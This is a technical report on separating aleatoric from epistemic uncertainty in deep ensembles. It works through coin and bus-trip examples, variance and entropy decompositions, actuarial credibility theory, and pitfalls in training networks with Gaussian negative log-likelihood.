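# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep ensembles, and when a wide prediction set is the right output

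## Two reasons a prediction can be uncertain

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and it remains even for someone who knows the exact probabilities of each outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the probabilities themselves, which more information could settle. Machine-learning researchers often estimate both with a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks that they train separately on the same task and then compare.

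Two bets at even odds show the difference. In the first, the bettor knows that the coin is fair. In the second, the bettor knows that the coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. The probability of heads is one half in both bets, and a bettor who must pick a side has no reason to prefer one bet to the other. After the bettor watches one toss, the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half for the fair coin, but it becomes 1 or 0 for the fixed coin.

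A coin lands heads with probability θ. The bettor's probability of heads is the average of all the values of θ the bettor thinks possible, weighted by their plausibility. With the fair coin, all the weight is on θ = 1/2, so the average is 1/2. With the fixed coin, half the weight is on 0 and half on 1, so the average is ½·0 + ½·1, which is also 1/2. The weights therefore can't be recovered from the average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) make the same point in their survey, *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, with a coin about which the bettor knows nothing, so that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible and the average is again 1/2.

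The unknown coin is closer to what a learning algorithm faces, because data reduce the ignorance gradually. After n tosses with h heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Laplace. If the first toss lands heads, the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, it is 51/102, or 1/2 again, but the bettor now has good evidence that the coin is close to fair, and further tosses will barely change the probability. Part of the uncertainty was epistemic before the first toss, but nearly all of it is now aleatoric.

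The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't matter for a single forced bet. A US panel on earthquake hazard illustrates this with a coin flip in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. Before the flip, all the uncertainty is aleatory (the engineers' spelling), and after the flip but before anyone looks, it is all epistemic, yet a rational person should bet the same way at both moments. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant the point, which they say Bayesians often raise, but reply that people frequently don't have to decide immediately. They can decline, wait or collect data, and then it matters a great deal whether data would help. Watching one toss before betting would help with the fixed coin but not with the fair one.

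The kind of uncertainty also matters when there is more than one bet. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn structural engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. The chance of ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin and 1 in 2 with the fixed one. An engineer who is unsure how strong a batch of steel is, and who treats that uncertainty as independent for each of ten beams made from it, will badly understate the risk that all ten fail.

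### The terms, with a bus

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a bus trip will last (the *target*) from the route, the hour and the weather (the *inputs*).

A *predictive distribution* is the probabilities a model assigns to the possible values of the target for a given input. For the duration of one trip, it might be a bell curve centred on 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

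A *deep ensemble* is a set of neural networks, called *members*, each trained separately on the same records. Usually they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *SIPTA Summer School*, describe the standard use, which is to average the members' predictions and take their disagreement as a practical measure of epistemic uncertainty. On a busy bus route, the predictions of five members might all centre on about 30 minutes. On a route that opened last week, they might centre on 22, 27, 33, 41 and 50. The bus company can reduce that disagreement by recording more trips, but more records of the same kind won't reduce the variation in trip time caused by red lights.

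A *prediction set* is a set of values, or an interval, with a stated probability of containing the target, for example "between 22 and 38 minutes, with probability 90%". When the target is a label, the set is a short list, such as "cold or flu".

*Coverage* is how often prediction sets contain the target. Marginal coverage averages over all inputs, while conditional coverage holds the input fixed. Suppose four trips in five run by day, and the company's intervals cover 95% of day trips but only 70% of night trips. Marginal coverage is then the promised 90%, even though coverage at night is much lower. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability. Conformal prediction, which sizes prediction sets from a model's errors on held-out data, guarantees marginal coverage.

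*Abstention* means returning no prediction for an input, as when the bus app shows a dash for a route that is missing from its records. Researchers also call this "rejection" or "refusal", but it differs from a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request, which depends on what the system ought to help with rather than on whether it has anything useful to predict. Some researchers also use "abstention" for incomplete answers. *Reliable Multi-class Classification based on Pairwise Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, a 2018 conference paper, uses "partial abstention" for cases where a method only partly ranks the possible classes. From here on, this report uses the narrower sense, so a wide prediction set counts as an answer rather than an abstention.

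*Regret* is the loss of a prediction minus the loss of the best prediction available to someone who knows the true distribution. Suppose a forecast p of heads is scored by its squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A forecast of 1/2 then loses 1/4 on either coin, whichever way it lands. With the fair coin, someone who knows the true distribution would also forecast 1/2 and lose 1/4, so the regret is zero. With the fixed coin, that person would know the side, forecast it, and lose nothing, so the entire loss of 1/4 was avoidable and counts as regret.

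### Irreducible, given what?

Aleatoric uncertainty, usually described as irreducible, is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Someone who knows only that a die was thrown can do no better than assign each face a probability of 1/6. If they also learn how fast the die left the hand and how it was spinning, some faces become more likely than others.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect in a small classification problem. With only one feature, the two classes overlap, and points in the overlap look random. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely and removes the randomness, but a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. As a rule, they say, adding inputs lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty.

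The National Academies earthquake panel found that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can depend on the choice of model. For a site in the eastern United States, an analyst can treat earthquakes as random events scattered evenly over a region, or can model individual faults whose number, position and stress are poorly known. According to the panel, the total uncertainty about future earthquakes and the average hazard are about the same in both models, but the epistemic share is much greater in the model with faults. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately a lack of knowledge, a view some leading probability theorists have held.

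Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the type of model allowed. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will have some error however large the dataset. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore split epistemic uncertainty in two. *Approximation uncertainty* concerns the gap between the trained model and the best model of its type, and it shrinks as data accumulate. *Model uncertainty* concerns the gap between the best model of that type and the best predictor of any type, and only a better type of model can reduce it. They think that model uncertainty nearly vanishes for deep neural networks, which can represent almost any relationship, but that approximation uncertainty tends to be large for them, especially where data are sparse. All of this assumes that the process generating the data does not change. If it may change, as when someone may swap a coin between tosses, past data are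 a poor guide even to how uncertain a prediction should be.

### From risk analysis to machine learning

"Aleatoric" means relating to chance, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. Machine-learning papers usually trace the pair to risk analysis, and specifically to a 1996 paper by Hora. Analysts used the distinction that same year to assess the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how they separated the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years from their own uncertainty about many of the numbers in the calculation.

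In 2009, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen proposed a practical definition that depends on the modeller's judgement. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none.

*Reliable classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014) was an early use of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, motivated by medical diagnosis, though Lawrence had used the terms in 2012. The distinction became popular only after Gal's work of 2016 and a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal that applied it to computer vision. In risk analysis, the person who lacks knowledge is an analyst, who can examine a model and judge which uncertainties further study might reduce. Machine learning researchers are concerned with what a learning algorithm doesn't know, and they want a number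 for each kind of uncertainty at every input, without a person to make that judgement.

Engineers still use the terms. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but the engineer's model of it is estimated from past records, and more records would improve the model. So the estimate of the aleatoric part is itself epistemically uncertain.

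### The dispute over definitions

In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) collected existing definitions and found that several contradict each other. Their first example is in effect a coin that always lands the same way, where a learner has narrowed the possibilities to θ = 0 or θ = 1. The definitions disagree about whether the learner's epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum or close to zero.

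Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the candidate models. A common measure is mutual information, the expected number of bits one would gain about the next outcome by learning which candidate is right. The fixed coin scores 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way outcome, while the unknown coin, with every θ equally plausible, scores only about 0.28. Others, including Wimmer and colleagues, want the measure to fall as the set of candidates shrinks. Their axioms reverse the ranking: the fixed coin scores close to zero, because only two candidates are left, and the unknown coin scores highest. A third group measures how near an input lies to the training data, which can't be applied to the coins until the training data are specified.

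The definition of aleatoric uncertainty is also ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues return to the example of the straight line and the curve, where the error that remains with unlimited data is aleatoric if the word means "what the best model of this type cannot remove", and epistemic if a better type of model counts as a remedy. They add the example of a chatbot that receives an ambiguous question. Its uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given the conversation so far, but reducible if it can ask what the user meant.

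Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* and call the popular view incoherent. They argue that researchers use the two terms for many different quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average randomness that a model's candidate versions predict, and the uncertainty a model would still have after training on unlimited data. These quantities can coincide but generally differ.

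The paper's remedy is to start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss, under current beliefs, of the action that looks best. The choice of loss determines the measure, with squared error giving the variance and logarithmic loss giving the entropy. The reducible part is today's uncertainty minus what one would expect to remain after unlimited further data. Computing it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the plan for gathering data. This approach is cleaner than anything it would replace, but it is hard to use directly because nobody has unlimited data. The paper advises practitioners to put less emphasis on the full split and estimate what they would gain from a finite batch of new data.

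Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already conceded that the two kinds are not absolute and that a change of inputs or model can turn one into the other. They still defend the distinction because a single probability cannot separate a forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 50% from one whose best guess is 20% but who has hardly any data. Anyone who can wait, decline or collect more data needs to know which kind of forecaster they are relying on. That seems right, and it is compatible with the critics' position. Kirchhof and colleagues are willing to keep the terms but ask people who use them to say exactly what they mean.

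From here on, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the target that would remain even if we knew its true distribution given the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that distribution, which more data or a better model could reduce. These definitions settle the disputed cases by convention. The inputs are fixed, so learning the die's spin or asking the chatbot's user a follow-up question creates a new problem with its own aleatoric uncertainty. The straight line's leftover error counts as epistemic. All the uncertainty about the fixed coin is also epistemic, and it counts as large because later sections measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement.

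The convention's drawback is that nobody can observe the true distribution, so an ensemble can only estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that such estimates can be far off when data are few, even in toy problems where every calculation is exact. For example, five networks trained on the same thirty night buses may agree closely on how much night journeys vary and still all be wrong.

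## Computing the two terms from an ensemble's outputs

Suppose a bus company has trained an ensemble of M networks to predict how long trips will last. For a given trip, member m outputs a mean μₘ, its predicted duration, and a variance σₘ², the predicted spread of durations around that mean. (The next section covers how a network learns to predict a variance.) The company weights the members equally, so drawing a duration from the combined predictive distribution means picking a member uniformly at random and then drawing from that member's distribution.

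### The law of total variance

The variance of such a draw has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | member)] + Var(E[Y | member])

Here Y is the duration, E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given the choice of member". To prove the law, let μ̄ be the average of the members' means. A draw from member m differs from μ̄ by

Y − μ̄ = (Y − μₘ) + (μₘ − μ̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (Y − μₘ)² + 2(Y − μₘ)(μₘ − μ̄) + (μₘ − μ̄)². Now average over many draws from member m. The first square averages to σₘ², by the definition of variance. The cross term averages to zero, because the draws fall above and below μₘ by amounts that cancel, while μₘ − μ̄ stays the same from draw to draw. The last square is a constant. Averaging what remains over all the members gives

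total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is the *within-member variance*, the average of the predicted variances, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the *between-member variance*, the variance of the predicted means. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the same formula and describes it as exact if the members predict bell curves. But the proof uses only means and variances, so the formula is exact for distributions of any shape, as long as the variances are finite.

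For example, a five-member ensemble might predict the durations of two trips. Input A is a trip on a busy route, for which the members predict means of 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2 minutes, with an average variance of 8.98. Input B is a trip on a route that opened last week, for which they predict means of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 minutes, each with a variance of 1.

For A, the means differ from their average of 10 by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The squares add up to 0.10, so the between-member variance is 0.02 and the total is 8.98 + 0.02 = 9. For B, the squared differences are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, so the between-member variance is 8 and the total is 1 + 8 = 9. Both predictions have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3. If the company published only those two numbers, nobody could tell the routes apart, even though recording more trips could remove most of B's variance and almost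 none of A's.

The two predictive distributions still have different shapes. If the members predict bell curves, the mixture for A is close to a single bell curve, while the mixture for B is nearly flat between 7 and 13 minutes. The chance of a trip longer than 16 minutes is about 2.3% for A and 0.5% for B. So the total variance alone doesn't determine how wide a prediction set should be.

### Members that predict no variance

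The variance across the members' predictions estimates only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, though people often treat it as the total or even as the aleatoric part. The aleatoric part is estimated by the within-member variance, which is the average of the variances that the members predict for the target. It can't be computed from an ensemble whose members output only a best guess.

Five networks of that kind might output 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2 minutes for input A. The only variance we can compute from these outputs is 0.02, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.14 minutes. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean would run from 9.7 to 10.3 minutes. If trips really vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, more than nine in ten will fall outside that interval. Training 500 networks instead of five would measure their disagreement more accurately,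 but it still wouldn't measure how much red lights make trip times vary.

The company could estimate the missing variance from the networks' errors on trips held out of training. That gives one average for all trips unless someone models how the errors depend on the inputs, and the errors also include the networks' own mistakes. A single network that predicts both a mean and a variance lacks the epistemic term instead, because there are no other networks to compare its predictions with.

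### The same two terms in insurance

Actuaries have long used the same decomposition under different names. They call the within-member variance the *expected value of the process variance* and the between-member variance the *variance of the hypothetical means*. Their "members" are policyholders, such as drivers. A driver's hypothetical mean is their long-run average cost, and the process variance is how much their actual claims vary around it from year to year.

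The classical approach, as Bühlmann described it, was to take a homogeneous group of risks and find the one proper rate for all of them. In 1967 he proposed a method in *Experience Rating and Credibility* that no longer required actuaries to sort risks into homogeneous classes. The estimate for one driver is a weighted average of the driver's own record and the average for everyone. The weight on the driver's own record is the *credibility* Z. With n observations it is

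Z = n / (n + K)

where K, as Hewitt explained in a review of Bühlmann's work, is the expected value of the process variance divided by the variance of the hypothetical means. If claims vary wildly from year to year but drivers are much alike, K is large and a driver's own record counts for little.

The formula also shows that the split determines how much the bus company can learn from one new trip. If we treat the five members as five equally plausible descriptions of a route, K is 8.98/0.02 = 449 for A and 1/8 for B. If the next trip on each route takes 13 minutes, the estimated mean for A moves from 10 to 10.007 minutes, while the estimate for B moves to about 12.7. The company would need 449 recorded trips on route A before they carried as much weight as the ensemble's prediction.

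The variance of the hypothetical means is also the part of the uncertainty that repeated observations share. *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters*, a paper in an actuarial journal, gives this variance as the covariance between one risk's claims in two different years. The ten steel beams from one batch had the same kind of dependence. Suppose a planner cares about the average of 100 trips on each route, and that the chance delays on different trips are independent. The between-member variance stays the same and the within-member variance shrinks by a factor of 100, so the variance of the average is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11 for A and 8 + 0.01 = 8.01 for B.

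The comparison with insurance is limited because an insurer's portfolio contains real drivers who differ from one another, while the members of an ensemble are competing descriptions of the same trip. Their spread depends on how the company trained them. If all the networks make the same mistake, K comes out too large and the formula gives new evidence too little weight.

### Dividing by M or by M − 1

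The between-member variances of 0.02 and 8 come from dividing by M, the number of members. Dividing by M − 1 gives 0.025 for A and 10 for B. By default, NumPy's variance function divides by M, while PyTorch's divides by M − 1.

Dividing by M gives the variance of the mixture of these five members, and the two terms add up exactly to the total only with this divisor. Dividing by M − 1 estimates how much the means would vary across all the networks that the same training procedure could produce with other seeds. The five means lie closer, on average, to their own average than to that of the larger population, so if the population variance is τ², the expected sum of their squared deviations is (M − 1)τ² rather than Mτ². With five members, dividing by M therefore underestimates τ² by 20% on average. M is the right divisor for the variance of the published prediction, and M − 1 is right for estimating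 what a sixth network might predict. Mixing the two conventions would give B a total variance of 9 in one table and 11 in another.

Five members are a small sample under either choice. If the means come from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the population variance at B runs from about 3.6 to 83. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each network is expensive to train. They expect such small ensembles to systematically miss less likely possibilities, which distorts the estimate of epistemic uncertainty in particular.

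### Members that output samples

Some networks output neither a mean nor a variance, only random draws from their predictive distribution. One can still compute both terms by drawing n values from each member and taking the mean and variance of each set. The trouble is that each sample mean misses the member's true mean by chance, with a variance of σₘ²/n. The sample means would differ even if all the members were identical. On average,

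variance of the sample means = between-member variance + within-member variance / n

with division by M − 1 for both variances of means.

For A with n = 10, the variance of the sample means is 0.025 + 0.898, or about 0.92, which is 37 times the true disagreement. For B it is 10 + 0.1 = 10.1, only 1% too high. The bias counts some aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic, and it is worst when the target is noisy and the members agree.

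The remedy is to estimate the within-member variance from the draws, dividing by n − 1 for each member, and subtract 1/n of it from the variance of the sample means. Insurers have to make a similar correction because they see only a few years of claims from each policyholder. The Society of Actuaries' teaching material includes a proof that the insurers' estimators of the two terms are unbiased.

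Subtracting the inflation of 0.90 gives an estimate that is right on average but can still be useless in a single case. With five members and ten draws each, the 0.92 for A has a standard error of about 0.65, so the subtraction can't recover a true value of 0.025. The result will fall below zero more than half the time. Even reducing the inflation to the size of the true disagreement takes about 360 draws per member. A network that can output its mean and variance directly avoids the problem.

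### When the target is a label

A diagnosis of "cold" or "flu" has no mean, so for classification researchers usually replace variance with entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

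The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total gives the mutual information, which estimates the epistemic part. It equals the average divergence of the members' probabilities from their average, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the members agree.

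Suppose every member gives flu a probability of 0.5. The total entropy and the average member entropy are both 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is 0. Now suppose half the members give flu a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01. The averaged probability is still 0.5, so the total entropy is still 0.693. But each member's own entropy is only 0.056, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.637. A doctor who sees only the averaged probability can't distinguish an ambiguous case from strong disagreement among the members.

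The averaging has to use probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, changes the confidence of the result. Two members that give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 average to 0.745, but averaging their logits gives a probability of 0.91. Subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy at 0.91 gives −0.07 nats, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative.

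Variance can handle labels too if each class gets its own indicator, a number that is 1 when the class occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the law of total variance to these indicators. If a member gives a class the probability θ, the variance it predicts for the indicator is θ(1 − θ), and so

variance of the indicator = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

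The measure for the whole prediction is the sum over the classes, and Sale and colleagues allow the classes to have different weights. The table gives the figures for one class. In each ensemble except the first, half the members give the first probability and half give the second.

| Members' probabilities | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Average of θ(1 − θ) | Variance of θ |
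|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.79 and 0.99 | 0.347 | 0.285 | 0.062 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.01 |

An ensemble member predicting trip times can pair any mean with any variance, but with two classes, a single probability θ determines both. The average of θ across members fixes the total variance, so more disagreement between members always means a lower average of θ(1 − θ).

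### The case against the entropy measures

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy split but doubt that its parts should be called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that measures of these uncertainties should have and check whether the entropy measures have them.

Epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing. Mutual information is only 0.28 bits for the unknown coin, which counts against it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The average entropy makes up the other 0.72 bits of the coin's 1-bit total, although the learner has seen no data. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

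The objection is fair, but a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty can be estimated only from disagreement among its members' predictions. Low mutual information is weak evidence that this uncertainty is low, since the predictions can agree even when the training data don't support them.

Their complaint about the average entropy seems to me the more serious one in practice, because people read that number as noise in the data.

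A learner who finds every θ equally plausible can infer only that the coin's true entropy is between 0 and 1 bit, but the formula still returns 0.72. It would also return 0.72 for someone drawing a coin from a box known to hold coins of every bias in equal numbers. In that case the figure is meaningful because it is the average entropy of the coins in the box. As long as epistemic uncertainty remains, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty depends on it and may be too high or too low.

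Epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same when every member's probability moves by the same amount, because the shift doesn't change how much is known. Mutual information doesn't have this property. In the table, 0.4 and 0.6 are as far apart as 0.79 and 0.99, but the second pair has three times the mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues shift a belief spread evenly over the range 0.3 to 0.7 to the range 0.45 to 0.85, and report that mutual information rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the increase is real but much smaller than they report.

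Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should sum to total uncertainty. At the start of learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, they are equal, so additivity implies zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. One solution is to drop the common scale, and they cite a proposal by Hüllermeier and others in which epistemic uncertainty can be twice as large as aleatoric.

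Their experiments used ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and then samples variations of its weights. When they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of two image collections, they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards a constant, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank the images to about 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric estimate rose as expected, but the epistemic estimate barely moved. In a third test, they trained the models on rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. Almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace approximation, while both estimates rose with the deep ensemble. Nobody knows the true uncertainties for the photographs, so these results are departures from the researchers' expectations rather than measured errors. They still suggest that the two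 estimates move together, and a later section reports how strongly they correlate.

### The variance-based reply

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, which four of the five critics co-wrote, withdraws one of the objections. The earlier paper claimed that mutual information can fall when a belief spreads out around an unchanged mean, but the later one proves that it can't. The divergence from a fixed average is a convex function, so spreading a belief out around the same mean can't lower the expected divergence. The earlier paper's example didn't test the claim because it moved the mean from 0.7 to 0.5.

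The main proposal is to use variance instead of entropy. Variance passes the test of position because adding a constant to every member's probability leaves the variance of θ unchanged. Both pairs in the table have a variance of 0.01.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how errors are penalized. Someone who forecasts 0.99 for an event whose true probability is 0.79 will sometimes be almost certain of the wrong outcome. Logarithmic loss gives a large penalty for this, so disagreement near 0 or 1 should count for more when that loss is used. With squared error, a gap of 0.2 adds the same expected loss at any probability.

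Using variance doesn't resolve the objection about ignorance. The variance of θ is 0.25 for the fixed coin and 0.083 for the coin the learner knows nothing about, so the ranking is the same as with mutual information. Sale and colleagues acknowledge the failure but reply that the requirement is controversial and hard to satisfy. Wimmer and colleagues also object that total entropy depends only on the averaged probability, not on how spread out the belief is. The total variance of an indicator has the same defect, as the first three rows of the table show. Sale and colleagues state that their measures meet the strict requirement on spread, but their proof covers only the epistemic term.

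*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) offers a second reply, which defends adding the two terms by defining all three quantities as losses. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available forecast, as in Bickford Smith and colleagues' proposal. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of the best forecast made knowing the true θ. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, the expected reduction in loss from learning θ. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy split, and squared error gives the variance split.

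Under these definitions, the two terms add up to the total because the epistemic term is the difference between the total and the aleatoric term. It equals the expected regret of the best forecast, which for the fixed coin under squared error is the 1/4 from the earlier example. Although the addition is justified, the aleatoric term is still an average over the learner's beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, so Wimmer and colleagues' warning about it still applies.

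The label-wise approach also keeps the figures for each class separate before summing them. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on scans of patients with melanoma, lung cancer or lymphoma and of people without malignant lesions. For one scan, the ensemble had low aleatoric and negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma, but both were high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask experts to label more scans of those two diseases, whereas a single figure for the whole prediction wouldn't show which labels to collect. This is one illustrative scan, and the paper doesn't measure how much labelling the method would save.

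The choice between entropy and variance made little difference on standard tests. Sale and colleagues had ensembles of five networks reject the images with the highest uncertainty, and accuracy on the remaining images rose in almost the same way with either measure. They also tested how well the epistemic term detects unfamiliar images, using the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher value than a random familiar one as the score. For networks trained on clothing images and shown handwritten digits, variance scored 0.882 and mutual information 0.895, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. For networks trained on photographs of objects and animals and shown house numbers, the scores were 0.761 and 0.760.

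### Pairwise and variance-gated measures

Some researchers compare the members with one another instead of with their average. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a measure by Schweighofer and colleagues that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, over all pairs of members. It responds more strongly to disagreement than mutual information does, but it has no upper limit. For the ensemble split between 0.99 and 0.01, it is 2.25 nats. If the members move to 0.9999 and 0.0001, it doubles to 4.6, while mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.692. One member that gives a class almost no probability can therefore dominate the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded and avoids this problem, but it is less sensitive. Both measures compare every pair, so the computation grows with the square of the number of members.

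*Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2025) adjusts the probabilities before computing any entropies. It multiplies each class's probability by a gate, 1 − exp(−μ/(kσ)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' probabilities for that class and k is a sensitivity setting that the user chooses. It then rescales the results to add up to 1 and applies the usual entropy split. This gives less weight to classes on which the members disagree. With two classes, however, if half the members give the first class 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, both classes have the same μ and σ. Their gates are therefore equal, and rescaling restores the original probabilities.

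The results for variance gating are preliminary, but the experiments revealed a problem with every measure of disagreement. Gillis and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 members that differ only in their last layer. In some runs, the members started out diverse but became nearly identical as training continued. Their disagreement fell almost to zero without any new data, so the low epistemic estimate reflected only the length of training.

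## Training the members so that each term can be trusted

The formulas for the two terms take the members' means and variances as given. How the company trains the networks affects whether the within-member variance resembles the true noise and whether the between-member variance resembles the model's epistemic uncertainty.

### The standard recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the usual method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The leading alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights and is slower and harder to train. They proposed training several ordinary networks with one change to the output. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and a function applied to the second output keeps it positive. Training minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,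 which for a trip of duration y is

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

plus a constant. The loss for regression goes back to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend. A large σ² makes the second part smaller but the first part bigger. If a trip predicted to take 30 minutes takes 40, the loss is 3.61 with a variance of 25, 2.80 with a variance of 100 and 3.12 with a variance of 400. For a single trip, the best variance is the squared error itself, here 100.

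Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members that all train on the whole dataset and differ only in their seeds. To make calculations easier, they replaced the mixture of the members' predictions with a single bell curve with the same mean and variance. Their recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

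In a test on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, training networks to output a variance gave better uncertainty estimates than the common shortcut of training them to output only a best guess and measuring the spread of their guesses. Ensembling helped most far from the training points.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates. The main drawback is still the amount of computation they need. Variants that need less share most of the layers between members or save several versions of a network during one training run. Some single-network methods detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as deep ensembles do.

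### How errors in the mean become noise

Suppose many trips have the same inputs, and a network's mean for them is stuck at μ. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to σ² to zero gives

σ² = average of (y − μ)² = true noise variance + (true mean − μ)²

The variance output approaches the true noise variance only if the predicted mean is right. If trips average 30 minutes with a variance of 25, and the network predicts 34, the variance that best fits the data is 25 + 4² = 41. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) base much of their argument in *Position* on this result, which they take from a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

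The 41 accurately measures how far trips fall from the prediction, so an interval based on it will be about as wide as the network's errors require. But labeling all of it aleatoric would lead the company to blame red lights for 16 units of variance that a better model could remove. If all five members predict 34, the between-member variance is zero and nothing in the ensemble's output indicates the problem.

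Whatever the variance output, the average loss is lowest when μ equals the true mean, so the loss itself does not cause the wrong mean. A flexible enough network with unlimited data and a perfect training procedure would get both outputs right, but real training can stop well short of that.

### Poor fits that training then neglects

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that training with the Gaussian loss can stop far short of a good fit. They trained a network on a simple sine wave of height 0.4, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network found the curve within 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but with the Gaussian loss it still fitted much of the curve badly after 10 million. Changing the optimizer, the architecture or the training settings didn't solve the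 problem.

The cause lies in how strongly each point pulls on the mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ, which determines the size of the correction, is

(μ − y) / σ²

Early in training, the network fits roughly a straight line through the wave and raises its predicted variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balance, so little pushes the network away from this fit. When it begins to follow the curve in one region, its variance there shrinks and those points gain weight. If the network misses by about 0.01 in that region and by 0.3 elsewhere, and its variances match the squared errors, the same error counts 900 times as much in the well-fitted region. Training then concentrates on the points the network already fits. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often the network effectively sees each point. In their example, the effective chance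 of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

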